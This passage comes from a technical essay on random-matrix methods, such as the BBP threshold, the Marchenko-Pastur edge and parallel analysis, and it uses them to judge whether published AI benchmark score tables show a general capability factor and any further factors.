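| 1 | 0.077 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 3.19 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.294 | 6.15 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

At θ = 0.5, ranking the models by their first-component scores would be nearly useless, because the shared factor accounts for only 17% of the variance in those scores. The correct weights would raise this to 33%, and no choice of weights could remove the remaining noise. At θ = 5, the estimated weights are almost as good as the correct ones.

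In a finite table, the loadings of a weak factor can also be unstable. Nadler describes a sudden "loss of tracking", in which the largest noise eigenvalue overtakes the factor's eigenvalue and the first eigenvector switches to a random direction. If the factor is near the threshold, removing a few models from the table could cause this switch, and the loadings before and after would have little in common.

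The eigenvalue formula can also be solved for the strength of the factor, θ. For an observed eigenvalue λ above the edge, in noise units, θ is the larger solution of θ² − (λ−1−γ)θ + γ = 0. An eigenvalue of 2.25 in a table with γ = 0.125 gives θ = 1, whereas subtracting only the noise variance would give 1.25. The correction matters most for wide tables. With 500 questions and 24 models, a factor with θ = 10 has a population eigenvalue of 11 but an expected sample eigenvalue of about 34.

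### The smallest detectable correlation

For equally correlated benchmarks, the condition that θ exceed √γ becomes

$$\frac{r}{1-r}>\frac{1}{\sqrt{pn}}.$$

The smallest detectable correlation depends on p and n only through their product, the number of scores in the table. Doubling the number of benchmarks therefore lowers it as much as doubling the number of models, provided the new benchmarks share the factor equally.

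For twelve benchmarks and 96 models, the smallest detectable correlation is about 0.03. With that many models, the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.10, so a correlation of 0.03 is too small to detect from any single pair. It can be detected from the largest eigenvalue, which pools all 66 pairs. With 500 questions and 24 models, the smallest detectable correlation is about 0.009.

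A test on a real table needs a stronger factor than this. Above the threshold, and not too close to it, the largest eigenvalue is approximately normal with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\,(1+\theta)\sqrt{1-\frac{\gamma}{\theta^2}}.$$

For θ = 1, twelve benchmarks and 96 models, the largest sample eigenvalue has a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The Tracy-Widom formula puts the 95% point for noise at 1.92, so a test using that cutoff would detect the factor in roughly nine tables out of ten. At θ = 0.5, the mean is below 1.92, and the test would miss the factor more often than not. A correlation of 0.08 (θ = 1) is therefore a better guide than 0.03 (the theoretical threshold) to what an analyst could reliably find in a table this size.

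The calculation also assumes that every benchmark shares the factor. Suppose instead that only three of the twelve are correlated, each pair with correlation r, and the other nine are uncorrelated with any other benchmark. The first population eigenvalue is 1+2r, which exceeds the threshold of 1.354 only if r is above 0.18. For a factor shared by two benchmarks, r would have to exceed 0.35. The unrelated benchmarks add noise but no evidence of the factor, so a factor shared by only a few benchmarks can be quite strong and still go undetected in a table of many benchmarks.

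In a wide table, estimating a factor's loadings accurately requires a much higher correlation than detecting the factor. With 500 questions and 24 models, the squared overlap between the estimated and true loadings reaches 0.9 only when the questions correlate at about 0.27, thirty times the smallest detectable correlation. With twelve benchmarks and 96 models, a correlation of 0.13 is enough to reach the same overlap.

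### Factors below the threshold

The BBP transition limits what can be learned from the largest eigenvalue. Some researchers concluded that a factor could not be reliably detected below it, so the transition became known as the "impossibility threshold". Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, call this name overly pessimistic. They considered normal data with one factor in an unknown direction and studied how well any test using the sample eigenvalues could detect it.

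Whether a test can detect a factor below the threshold depends on which eigenvalues it uses. If it uses only the largest eigenvalue and has a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects a real factor 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. A likelihood-ratio test does better because it uses all the eigenvalues, and a weak factor slightly changes how they are spread within the bulk even though none leaves it. The likelihood ratio measures this change through the sum of $\ln(z_0-\lambda_j)$ over all the sample eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, where $z_0$ is (1+θ)(1+γ/θ). Above the threshold, $z_0$ is the position of the separated eigenvalue. The eigenvalues' distances from $z_0$ still carry information below the threshold, although no eigenvalue lies there.

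Onatski and colleagues give formulas for the best power that any eigenvalue test can achieve. The table evaluates them for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| θ as a fraction of √γ | Largest-eigenvalue test | Best test, noise variance unknown | Best test, noise variance known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 33% | 40% |

The column for an unknown noise variance is closer to the situation with standardised scores, where the total variance is fixed and carries no information. Power tends to 100% as θ approaches the threshold, but it rises steeply only at the very end of the range. At 90% of the threshold, the best test still misses about five factors in six. The likelihood-ratio test comes close to these limits. The threshold is therefore a good practical guide for a factor in an unknown direction, though not a strict barrier.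 Johnstone and Onatski, in *Testing in High-Dimensional Spiked Models*, study the same problem for five classes of classical multivariate tests, each with its own threshold.

The threshold also assumes that the shared variance lies along a few directions. Finotello, Lahoche and colleagues (2026), in *Data Field Theory*, review cases where it is spread over many. They cite work in which as few as ten directions, in matrices of about a thousand columns, caused clear departures from the spiked model's predictions. With enough directions, the shared variance stretches the upper end of the bulk without producing any isolated eigenvalue. Their own method looks for this stretching, and they report that it detects signals below the BBP threshold. Benchmarks that share many small, separate sources of variation could produce this pattern, which would show that the scores are not independent but would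 hardly support a single capability factor.

### Loadings chosen in advance

The eigenvalue tests search all p dimensions for the factor, which is unnecessary if theory provides a candidate direction beforehand. For a general capability, the obvious guess is that every benchmark loads equally, so the relevant composite is a plain average of the standardised scores.

Under pure noise, a composite with weights fixed in advance has variance 1. If those weights match the shared factor, the variance is 1+θ. The sample variance of n normal scores with true variance 1 has a standard error of about √(2/n), so the factor becomes noticeable when θ is on the order of √(2/n), regardless of the number of benchmarks.

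| Table | √γ | √(2/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmarks, 96 models | 0.354 | 0.144 |
| 500 questions, 24 models | 4.56 | 0.289 |

√γ is a limit for very large tables and √(2/n) is a standard error, so it is fairer to compare the tests at the same power. With twelve benchmarks and 96 models, a test of the average score at the 5% level detects a factor nine times out of ten when θ is about 0.53, whereas a test of the largest eigenvalue requires a θ of about 1. These values correspond to correlations between benchmarks of about 0.04 and 0.08. With 500 questions and 24 models, the average-score test reaches the same power at θ = 1.4, less than a third of the BBP threshold.

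For a correlation matrix, the variance of the equally weighted composite depends only on p and the mean correlation, so testing that variance is the same as testing whether the mean correlation exceeds zero. If the benchmarks in the twelve-by-96 table were unrelated, the mean correlation would have a standard error of 0.013, and a value above 0.021 would be significant at the 5% level.

The guess need not be exact. If its squared overlap with the true direction is q, the composite's variance is 1+qθ. For example, if the twelve benchmarks fell into three groups of four, with entries in v in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, equal weights would still capture 86% of θ. They would capture none of it if half the benchmarks rose with the factor and half fell equally, and a largest-eigenvalue test would then be the better choice. The analyst must also choose the weights before looking at the scores, because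 taking them from the first eigenvector of the same table would reintroduce the search over directions.

### More models or more benchmarks

As the number of models n grows while the number of benchmarks p stays fixed, √(p/n) shrinks towards zero, and the strength θ of any given factor eventually exceeds it. With 12 benchmarks and 5,000 models, for example, the threshold is about 0.05. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, note that there is no BBP transition when p/n tends to zero. Every factor is then visible, and its sample eigenvalue tends to the true value, 1+θ.

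Adding benchmarks has a less obvious effect, because it increases both the noise and the strength of any factor the new benchmarks share. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) shows that, for a single dominant factor, the outcome depends on the ratio p/(nλ₁), where λ₁ is the first population eigenvalue. The first sample eigenvector converges to the true direction if this ratio tends to zero and becomes useless if it tends to infinity. When every pair of benchmarks has correlation r, λ₁ grows in proportion to p, so the ratio stays close to 1/(nr) as benchmarks are added.

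More questions therefore make a factor easier to detect, but they cannot make its estimated loadings arbitrarily accurate. As p grows with n fixed, the overlap formula tends to nr/(nr+1−r). With 24 models and a correlation of 0.1, the squared overlap cannot exceed 0.73 however many questions are added, so raising it further requires more models.

Sakuma and Valeau also show that some error in the first eigenvalue remains even with far more models than benchmarks. They assume a population with some factors in fixed directions and others in directions set by a random rotation. An example might be a capability plus a nuisance effect, such as instrument drift in a laboratory, whose direction is unrelated to the capability. Two random directions in p dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, and their slight overlap shifts the population eigenvalues by an amount of order 1/p. Sampling error is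 of order 1/√n, and adding models reduces only this error.

Which error dominates therefore depends on p²/n, not p/n. If p²/n is large, the eigenvalue has the usual normal distribution. If it is small, the random shift dominates, and it is distributed as a weighted sum of squared normal variables. If it is moderate, both contribute.

For twelve benchmarks and 96 models, sampling error probably matters much more than the error from the random direction, although p²/n is 1.5, which would suggest that both matter. With a main factor of strength 4, a randomly oriented one of strength 1 and noise of variance 1, the standard deviation from sampling is 0.72 and the one from the random direction is 0.16. The two would be equal at about 2,000 models. The assumption of a random direction is also doubtful for benchmarks, because a nuisance such as a better prompt or more computing time would tend to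 raise most scores together, and so would point in nearly the same direction as the capability.

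## How far the first eigenvalue stands above the edge in AI benchmark data

The edge and the detection threshold depend only on a table's size, so anyone can calculate both for a published study without seeing its scores. Zhu describes one table in enough detail to check the comparison closely.

### Zhu's leaderboard snapshot

Zhu wanted to know whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that academic tests miss. The scores come from the public leaderboard of the firm Artificial Analysis, which Zhu saved on 6 July 2026, when it listed 548 configurations. The firm runs every model itself under one procedure, so differences between developers' testing methods do not affect the scores.

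Most configurations lacked some scores. Under a rule fixed in advance, Zhu kept a benchmark if at least 60 models had a score on it, and a model if it had scores on at least eight of the 13 benchmarks that passed. Zhu then set aside the only benchmark that uses images, because requiring it would have left at most 66 complete rows. That left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, and the other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

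Zhu analysed only the 96 of 421 configurations that had all twelve scores. Artificial Analysis had run three of the economic benchmarks on only 112 to 121 configurations, so these three largely determined which configurations were included. Zhu limits the conclusions to those 96.

The analysis plan set out four hypotheses with numerical thresholds. The first was that the leading factor would carry more than half of the common variance, and it carried 74.5%. The others concerned release date, a separate economic factor, and the prediction of held-out scores. According to file records, Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data. Zhu made it public only afterwards, and acknowledges that such timestamps are weaker evidence than a registry's. The plan also called for one row per base model, but the study used one per configuration.

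These weaknesses matter little for the first eigenvalue, because no plausible choice of rows or benchmarks would lower it from 9.53 to 1.79, the 95th percentile for random data.

The spike formula gives a similar value. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.79, the mean rank correlation in Zhu's table, the factor's strength θ would be 45 and the expected sample eigenvalue would be 9.72. The reported 9.53 differs from this by less than the sampling error, which would be about 0.3 for 96 independent models. The reported numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but this is hardly a test of the one-factor model, because a mean correlation that high guarantees a large first eigenvalue whatever the pattern of the correlations.

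### Other published tables

The 156-model analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026) also used scores from Artificial Analysis. It lists the loadings on its single factor but not the correlations or eigenvalues. The loadings run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, the loadings imply a mean correlation of 0.75 and a first eigenvalue of about 7.7.

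For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2024. Many were slight variations of each other, so they removed near-duplicates by comparing scores, names and parameter counts, which left 591. All 66 correlations between the twelve tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Less strict filtering left larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which gave very similar results.

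The table also includes two studies from earlier sections. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language puzzles. Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models on five benchmarks. Values marked with an asterisk were calculated from loadings, correlations or eigenvalues reported in the papers.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | γ | Edge | Mean correlation | First eigenvalue | Share of total variance | Factors kept |
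|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.125 | 1.83 | 0.79 (rank) | 9.53 | 79% | 1, parallel analysis |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 0.064 | 1.57 | 0.75* | 7.7* | 77%* | 1, parallel analysis |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.020 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 9.1* | 76%* | 1, parallel analysis |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 0.004 | 1.14 | 0.64 (rank) | 11.70 | 62%* | 5, parallel analysis |
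| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.263 | 2.29 | 0.87* | 4.50 | 90% | 1, Kaiser's rule |

Kearns's eigenvalue is a little low for the reported mean correlation of 0.64, which would require an eigenvalue of at least 12.5. Either the ordinary correlations average 0.59 or less, or the eigenvalue comes from a matrix with the specific variances removed, as in some versions of parallel analysis. In both cases, the eigenvalue is still far above the edge.

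The five rows are not fully independent confirmations. The first two studies used the same leaderboard a few months apart and share at least five benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac's data and Kearns's data both come from Hugging Face.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This result can't go in the table because each correlation uses only the models that have both scores, sometimes as few as five, so there is no single n from which to calculate an edge. A matrix assembled this way can also have negative eigenvalues, which is impossible when every correlation is calculated from the same set of models.

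### Sampling noise as an explanation

In Zhu's table, the smallest correlation that would lift the first eigenvalue above the bulk is about 0.03, and the observed mean correlation is nearly 28 times that. The ratio is about 30 for the 156-model analysis, about 60 for Ilić and Gignac, and over 180 for Kearns. It is only about nine for Krakauer's 19 models, and the large-table formulas are rough at that size, but the first eigenvalue of 4.50 is still close to the maximum of 5.

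This conclusion does not depend on the models being independent. If the 96 configurations in Zhu's table were so closely related that they carried only as much information as ten independent models, the edge would rise to 4.4, less than half the observed eigenvalue of 9.53. The edge would reach 9.53 only if they were equivalent to fewer than three independent models. Sampling noise is therefore not a plausible explanation for the first eigenvalue in any of the four larger tables.

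*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) applies the Marchenko-Pastur edge to benchmark correlations and concludes that any eigenvalue above the edge "indicates genuine correlation structure". That is too strong for an eigenvalue just above the edge, because noise alone sometimes produces one there. This caveat makes no practical difference for eigenvalues five or more times the edge.

But rejecting independence is a weak result, because anyone who has compared a small model from 2023 with a recent frontier system would expect their scores on different benchmarks to be related. Ali calls independence "the wrong null model" for comparisons across models and uses one in which every model has a single overall skill level. Under this null, the edge instead helps show whether anything remains after accounting for that skill.

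### Where the edge still matters

Eigenvalues after the first are much closer to the noise level. In Zhu's table, for instance, the second is 0.91, below the corresponding 95% point of 1.57.

The first eigenvalue is also close to the edge in very small tables. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis for each, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. With four benchmarks, no eigenvalue can exceed 4.

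| Period | Models | Edge | First eigenvalue | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 4.64 | 3.2 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 2.91 | 3.7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 3.08 | 3.2 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.6 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as the general factor weakening when reasoning models arrived, but warns that such small samples make the results provisional. The warning deserves more weight than the interpretation, because noise alone would typically produce a figure close to the observed 64%. The edge formula is unsuitable here, since it puts the edge above the largest possible eigenvalue in the first period and exactly at it in the last. By direct calculation, four unrelated benchmarks with normally distributed scores for four models would have a first eigenvalue of about 2.5 on average,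 or 62% of the variance.

Four models are too few to tell whether the factor weakened or disappeared, because a fairly strong factor could easily produce 64% too. *Phase Transitions and Order Parameters in Correlation Matrices* (2026) suggests that a largest eigenvalue compatible with the edge and its usual fluctuations "can be interpreted as part of the random background", but with so few models that interpretation would be as unsafe as Krakauer's.

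In tables of individual questions, the edge matters mainly for narrow skills. If only ten of the 391 questions in Ali's table of 24 models shared a skill and the rest were unrelated, those ten would have to correlate with each other at about 0.45 before their factor crossed the threshold.

*BenchScope* (2026) compared question-level results on 22 benchmarks with a random-matrix baseline, using the participation ratio, which is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio equals p if all p eigenvalues are equal and approaches 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates. For pure noise, n models and p questions give a ratio of about np/(n+p), which would be 22.6 for Ali's 24 models and 391 questions.

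The participation ratio was typically about a fifth of the noise value, ranging from 1.5% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, to 81% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. *BenchScope* concludes that every benchmark is "far more structured than a random matrix", which is convincing for most of them but less so for MuSR. The noise formula assumes that all entries have the same variance, but a question that half the models pass has about five times the variance of one that 95% pass. With equal numbers of each kind and many more models than questions, unstandardised answers would give a ratio of about 68% of the noise value even if answers to different questions were uncorrelated. The choice of centring also changed the absolute participation ratios by up to a factor of four.

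### Why percentages of variance are hard to compare

The share of variance explained is the most commonly quoted number in these studies, but the strength of the evidence depends on how far that share exceeds the edge. Krakauer's first eigenvalue explains 90% of the variance, which is only twice its edge of 46%. Kearns's explains 62%, but its edge is 6%, so the eigenvalue is ten times the edge and gives far stronger evidence against independence.

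The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the share is 67% with three benchmarks, 54% with twelve and 51% with fifty.

The share of variance attributed to the first factor can depend as much on the method as on the data. In Ilić and Gignac's published correlations, the first eigenvalue accounts for 76% of the variance, ten points more than their general factor does. Their bifactor model has a general factor for all twelve tests and a second factor for only the knowledge and reading tests. Variance that only those tests share goes to the second factor, but the first principal component picks up part of it. Kearns's data give 62% from the first eigenvalue, 72% of common variance from a five-factor solution, and 76% from a principal component analysis of the raw scores on 18 of the 19 subtasks.

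Zhu's estimates of the first factor's share of common variance are even less stable. The main analysis gave 74.5%, but the share rose to 90.2% with one row per base model, 91.8% with the bounded scores transformed, and 94.5% with rank correlations. Part of the variation may come from how the software divides variance among factors. Zhu's three factors together carry 10.45 units of variance, 7.79 of them on the first, but the data do not determine this division. If the same three factors were rotated so that the first carried as much as possible, the other two could carry at most about 0.91 each, the size of the second eigenvalue, and the first factor's share would be between 83% and 91%. A rise from 74.5% to 90% therefore need not mean that the benchmarks had become more alike.

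Even with the same benchmarks and the same method, the first component's share of the variance depends on which models are in the table. A group that ranges from very weak to very strong has a large spread in the common factor, while the specific variance may be no larger than in a narrower group. Suppose twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.79, and removing the strongest and weakest models halves the standard deviation of the factor. The factor's variance then falls to a quarter of its original value. If the specific variance stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.48 and the first component's share drops from 81% to 53%, although each benchmark score still depends on the factor in the same way.

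Epoch AI's data contain such a difference in range. Its scores for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart in capability will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Its Fiction.liveBench scores include only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can vary more between benchmarks.

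These problems also affect comparisons with people. Krakauer describes 90% as substantially stronger than the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests, and Ilić and Gignac similarly compare their 66% with a human range of 40–50%. Ilić and Gignac suggest two reasons for caution. Nine of their twelve tests come from one benchmark, MMLU, and they concede that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. Their tests are also much longer than human ones, with a median of 300 questions, which reduces measurement error. The median reliability (the share of score variance not due to measurement error) was 0.97, whereas they think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for people.

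Measurement error lowers correlations by a predictable amount. If the language models' tests had a reliability of 0.80 instead of 0.97, the mean correlation would fall from 0.73 to about 0.60. That is still above the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people, so reliability explains only part of the difference. The range of ability may explain more of it. Ilić and Gignac's sample runs from models with around a hundred million parameters to one with 238 billion, and no human sample varies as much on any equivalent measure.

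## Counting factors after the first

Benchmark scores are correlated, but how well one number summarises them depends on the eigenvalues after the first. Several studies of AI benchmarks use parallel analysis to decide how many of these to count. The method works well for a first factor, but when that factor is as large as the one in benchmark data, the method can almost never detect a second.

### Parallel analysis step by step

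Horn's idea was to compare each eigenvalue with the one in the same position in tables of pure noise. For twelve benchmarks and 96 models, the usual procedure is:

1. Compute the twelve eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a table of 96 rows and twelve columns with independent random numbers, then compute and sort its eigenvalues in the same way.
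3. Repeat step 2 many times. At each position, take the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues as the line to beat.
4. Compare the first real eigenvalue with the first line, the second with the second, and so on, and stop at the first failure. The number of eigenvalues that passed is the number of factors.

Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, note that Horn's original 1965 version of parallel analysis used the mean of the random eigenvalues as its threshold. This threshold is lenient because the first eigenvalue of a table of pure noise exceeds it about half the time.

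They also describe a permutation version, which Buja and Eyuboglu introduced in 1992. It replaces the random numbers in step 2 with the real scores, shuffled separately within each column. One model's mathematics score might end up in the same row as another model's coding score. Each column keeps its variance and any skew or ceiling, but the shuffling breaks any relationship between columns. By default, Dobriban and Owen's version makes 19 shuffled tables and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in all 19. If the benchmarks share nothing, the real table is in effect a twentieth shuffle, so the chance that it has the largest first eigenvalue is one in 20.

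Parallel analysis has done well in simulations where the true number of factors is known. When it errs, it usually finds too many factors. In one comparison that Dobriban and Owen cite, about 65% of its errors were overestimates. Step 4 explains how this can happen. If a table has one real factor, its second eigenvalue is the largest that the remaining noise produces. The method compares it with the second-largest eigenvalue from pure noise, which is a lower threshold than the largest would be.

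A strong first factor has the opposite effect, and the effect is much larger.

### How a dominant factor hides the others

The twelve eigenvalues in Zhu's table sum to 12 and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven, an average of 0.22. The random tables have no dominant factor, so their variance is spread over all twelve eigenvalues and the threshold for the second is 1.57. To reach that threshold, the second eigenvalue in Zhu's table would have had to account for 64% of the variance remaining after the first. It was 0.91, so parallel analysis kept one factor.

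More models would not have changed the result, although Zhu suggests that 96 are too few for this kind of test. As the number of models grows, every random eigenvalue approaches 1, so the threshold for the second eigenvalue falls from 1.57 towards 1 but never below it. If the second population eigenvalue is 0.91, parallel analysis will reject it in any sufficiently large table.

The random tables use noise of variance 1, which makes the test for a second factor too strict. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the variance left after the first factor is only 1−r per benchmark. For a table of this shape, this strictness and the leniency of step 4 roughly cancel when r is about 0.1. At r = 0.79, the cutoff for the second eigenvalue is about four times too high.

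An extreme case shows how much the first factor can hide. Suppose that four of the twelve benchmarks are exact copies of each other and all other pairs correlate at 0.79. The second eigenvalue would be only 0.62, even though the four copies have as much in common as possible.

This matters for Zhu's main question, whether the four economic benchmarks share a factor of their own. The plan required parallel analysis to find that factor after an adjustment for release date, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks. If the adjustment lowered them all to 0.65, even four identical economic benchmarks would give a second eigenvalue of about 1.0, well short of 1.57. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as unsupported. But the economic benchmarks correlated so highly with the rest that the test had very little chance of supporting it.

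When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded at 0.50 or higher on the same factor. Two benchmarks outside the economic group also loaded on it, at 0.82 and 0.69, so "economic" may not be the right name for it.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports an even more dominant first component. It applied parallel analysis to a 23×10 table of task scores, and only the first component passed, with 95.25% of the variance. No second component could have passed, because all the others together had less than 5% of the variance, while in random data of that shape the second component alone takes more than 10%.

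It is also unclear what the first component measures in the audit, which covers ten models and standardised the columns of its table. If the ten columns are the models, as the dimensions suggest, standardising them removed the differences in overall performance between models. A large first component would then mean that the models tend to score low on the same tasks, which is a different claim from the existence of a shared capability factor.

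### Comparing the second eigenvalue with the noise that is left

One correction is to set the noise variance to what remains after the first factor. In Zhu's table, the eleven eigenvalues after the first average 0.22. Multiplying this by (1+√(11/96))² gives an edge of about 0.40, and the second eigenvalue, 0.91, is more than twice that.

Braeken and van Assen's empirical Kaiser criterion makes nearly the same correction. Its line for the jth eigenvalue is

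$$\max\left\{\frac{p-(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{j-1})}{p-j+1}\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2,\ 1\right\}.$$

The fraction is the average variance left for the remaining eigenvalues, and the bracket is the Marchenko-Pastur factor. For Zhu's second eigenvalue, 0.91, the first expression gives a threshold of 0.41, but the criterion has a minimum threshold of 1, so it also rejects this eigenvalue. The minimum comes from Kaiser's argument that a factor should account for more variance than a single benchmark. That argument is much less convincing for a second factor, because the first already accounts for most of each benchmark's variance.

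Simply dropping the minimum would cause a different problem, because the edge of 0.40 assumes that every benchmark has about the same specific variance. If one benchmark has far more than the others, it can produce a large second eigenvalue by itself. The table compares two invented correlation patterns with Zhu's eigenvalues.

| Pattern | First eigenvalue | Second | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
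| Two groups of six: 0.85 within each group, 0.73 between them | 9.63 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Eleven benchmarks correlating at 0.84, and a twelfth at 0.27 with each of them | 9.49 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Zhu's table | 9.53 | 0.91 | 0.16 |

The first pattern has a real second factor that distinguishes the two groups. The second pattern has only one factor, and its second eigenvalue is almost entirely the specific variance of the odd benchmark. Both patterns nearly reproduce the observed eigenvalues. The second eigenvalue of 0.91 is therefore not evidence enough for a second shared factor, even though it is larger than noise with equal variance across benchmarks would explain.

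Removing the factors one at a time, which Dobriban and Owen call deflation, can separate these cases. After accepting the first factor, the analyst estimates its contribution to every score, subtracts it, and runs the permutation test on what remains. The shuffled columns keep their unequal variances. In the first pattern, each column has a remaining variance of about 0.20, shuffling gives a threshold of about 0.35, and the second factor passes easily. In the second pattern, the odd benchmark has a remaining variance of 0.90, so the shuffled tables also have a top eigenvalue of about 0.92 and the apparent factor fails. Zhu released the scores, so anyone could run this test on them.

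Deflation tends to find too many factors because each subtraction lowers the cutoff for the next factor, which may then pass and be subtracted in turn. Also, a factor just above the detection threshold has poorly estimated loadings, so subtracting it removes the wrong part of the scores. Dobriban and Owen therefore propose a stricter version that subtracts a factor only if that improves the estimate of the underlying signal. On data from the Human Genome Diversity Project, they judged that ordinary parallel analysis and plain deflation both kept too many factors, and that the stricter version was more accurate but conservative.

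The deterministic method in their title solves a different problem by ensuring that two analysts always get the same answer. It replaces the simulated tables with an edge calculated from the variance of each column. For standardised scores every variance is 1, and the method reduces to the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur edge, which is 1.83 for Zhu's table. It uses the same edge for every factor, so the second eigenvalue must exceed a higher threshold than the simulated line of 1.57, and the method needs deflation as much as the original does.

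### The second component in Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI also used parallel analysis and found a second component it called "borderline significant", with the rest consistent with noise. The first component accounts for about half the variance, so the masking is milder than in Zhu's table but still considerable. If the random data had the same total variance as the real data, halving the noise threshold to account for the first component would put the second at about twice that threshold. Some of the remaining components might also exceed it.

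The second component's largest positive weights are on tests of models acting as agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35). Its largest negative weights are on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as Claude's, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that score highest on the component all belong to that family, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.

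The five lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so the component could equally be described as a contrast between two developers. The calculation did not use the developers' names, so the component is unlikely to be pure sampling noise. However, several of the models are successive versions of one another, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar cases. Both could make a developer's typical profile look more distinct than it is.

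### How strong a narrow factor must be

Even with a corrected line, factors shared by only a few benchmarks are hard to find. Suppose m benchmarks have something in common beyond the general factor. The residual correlation is the correlation between the parts of their scores that the general factor does not explain. If it is ρ for every pair in the group, the group factor has strength (m−1)ρ in units of the remaining noise. An eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if

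$$\rho>\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{m-1}.$$

The formula assumes that the analyst can remove the general factor exactly. In practice, the first component also absorbs a share m/p of the group's shared variation, because the group's benchmarks contribute to that component too. That leaves a strength of about (m−1)ρ(1−m/p), which raises the threshold. The table gives the threshold with and without this adjustment for twelve benchmarks and 96 models. The fourth column converts the adjusted threshold to an ordinary correlation within the group, when all other pairs correlate at 0.79. The last column uses the earlier finding that, with data of this size, a factor needs a strength of about 1 for a test to detect it nine times out of ten.

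| Benchmarks in the group | Threshold, general factor known | Threshold in practice | Ordinary correlation at that threshold | Residual correlation for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.88 | not reached even at 1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An analyst could therefore count on finding a factor shared by four benchmarks only if their residual correlation were at least about 0.5. A weaker factor could easily matter to someone choosing a model for the kind of work those benchmarks test.

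Residual correlations are better than eigenvalues for detecting very small groups. With 96 models, a chance residual correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.10. After allowing for the 66 pairs searched, any correlation above about 0.34 would be significant. This test would clearly reveal a pair of near-duplicate benchmarks, which the eigenvalue test might miss.

### Stable, significant and reproducible factors

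At the other extreme, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reported eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They called the factors "skills" and gave them names such as general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule, which accepts some noise factors in a table of this shape, and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. A table of pure noise with the same shape would need about 22 components to reach 85%, so the data certainly have structure. But the 85% requirement doesn't compare individual factors with noise, so it can't show that the eighth factor is real, even though the first few are.

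Maimon and colleagues instead tested the solution's stability by measuring how far the factors rotated when they changed the data. Removing any one task rotated the factors by at most 2.4°, and removing a random 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14°. This suggests that the solution isn't very sensitive to individual models. However, the full and reduced tables in the second test share 70% of the models, so some agreement is guaranteed, including agreement about chance patterns in those models' scores.

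A second analysis, of a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, used a harder comparison. It extracted six factors, then fitted the factor model separately to 80% of the leaderboard's models and to the other 20%. The first three factors agreed well across the two sets, but the fifth and sixth differed by more than 70°. The sixth did not reproduce even though its eigenvalue was larger than random data produced. The smaller set may have had too few models to estimate it.

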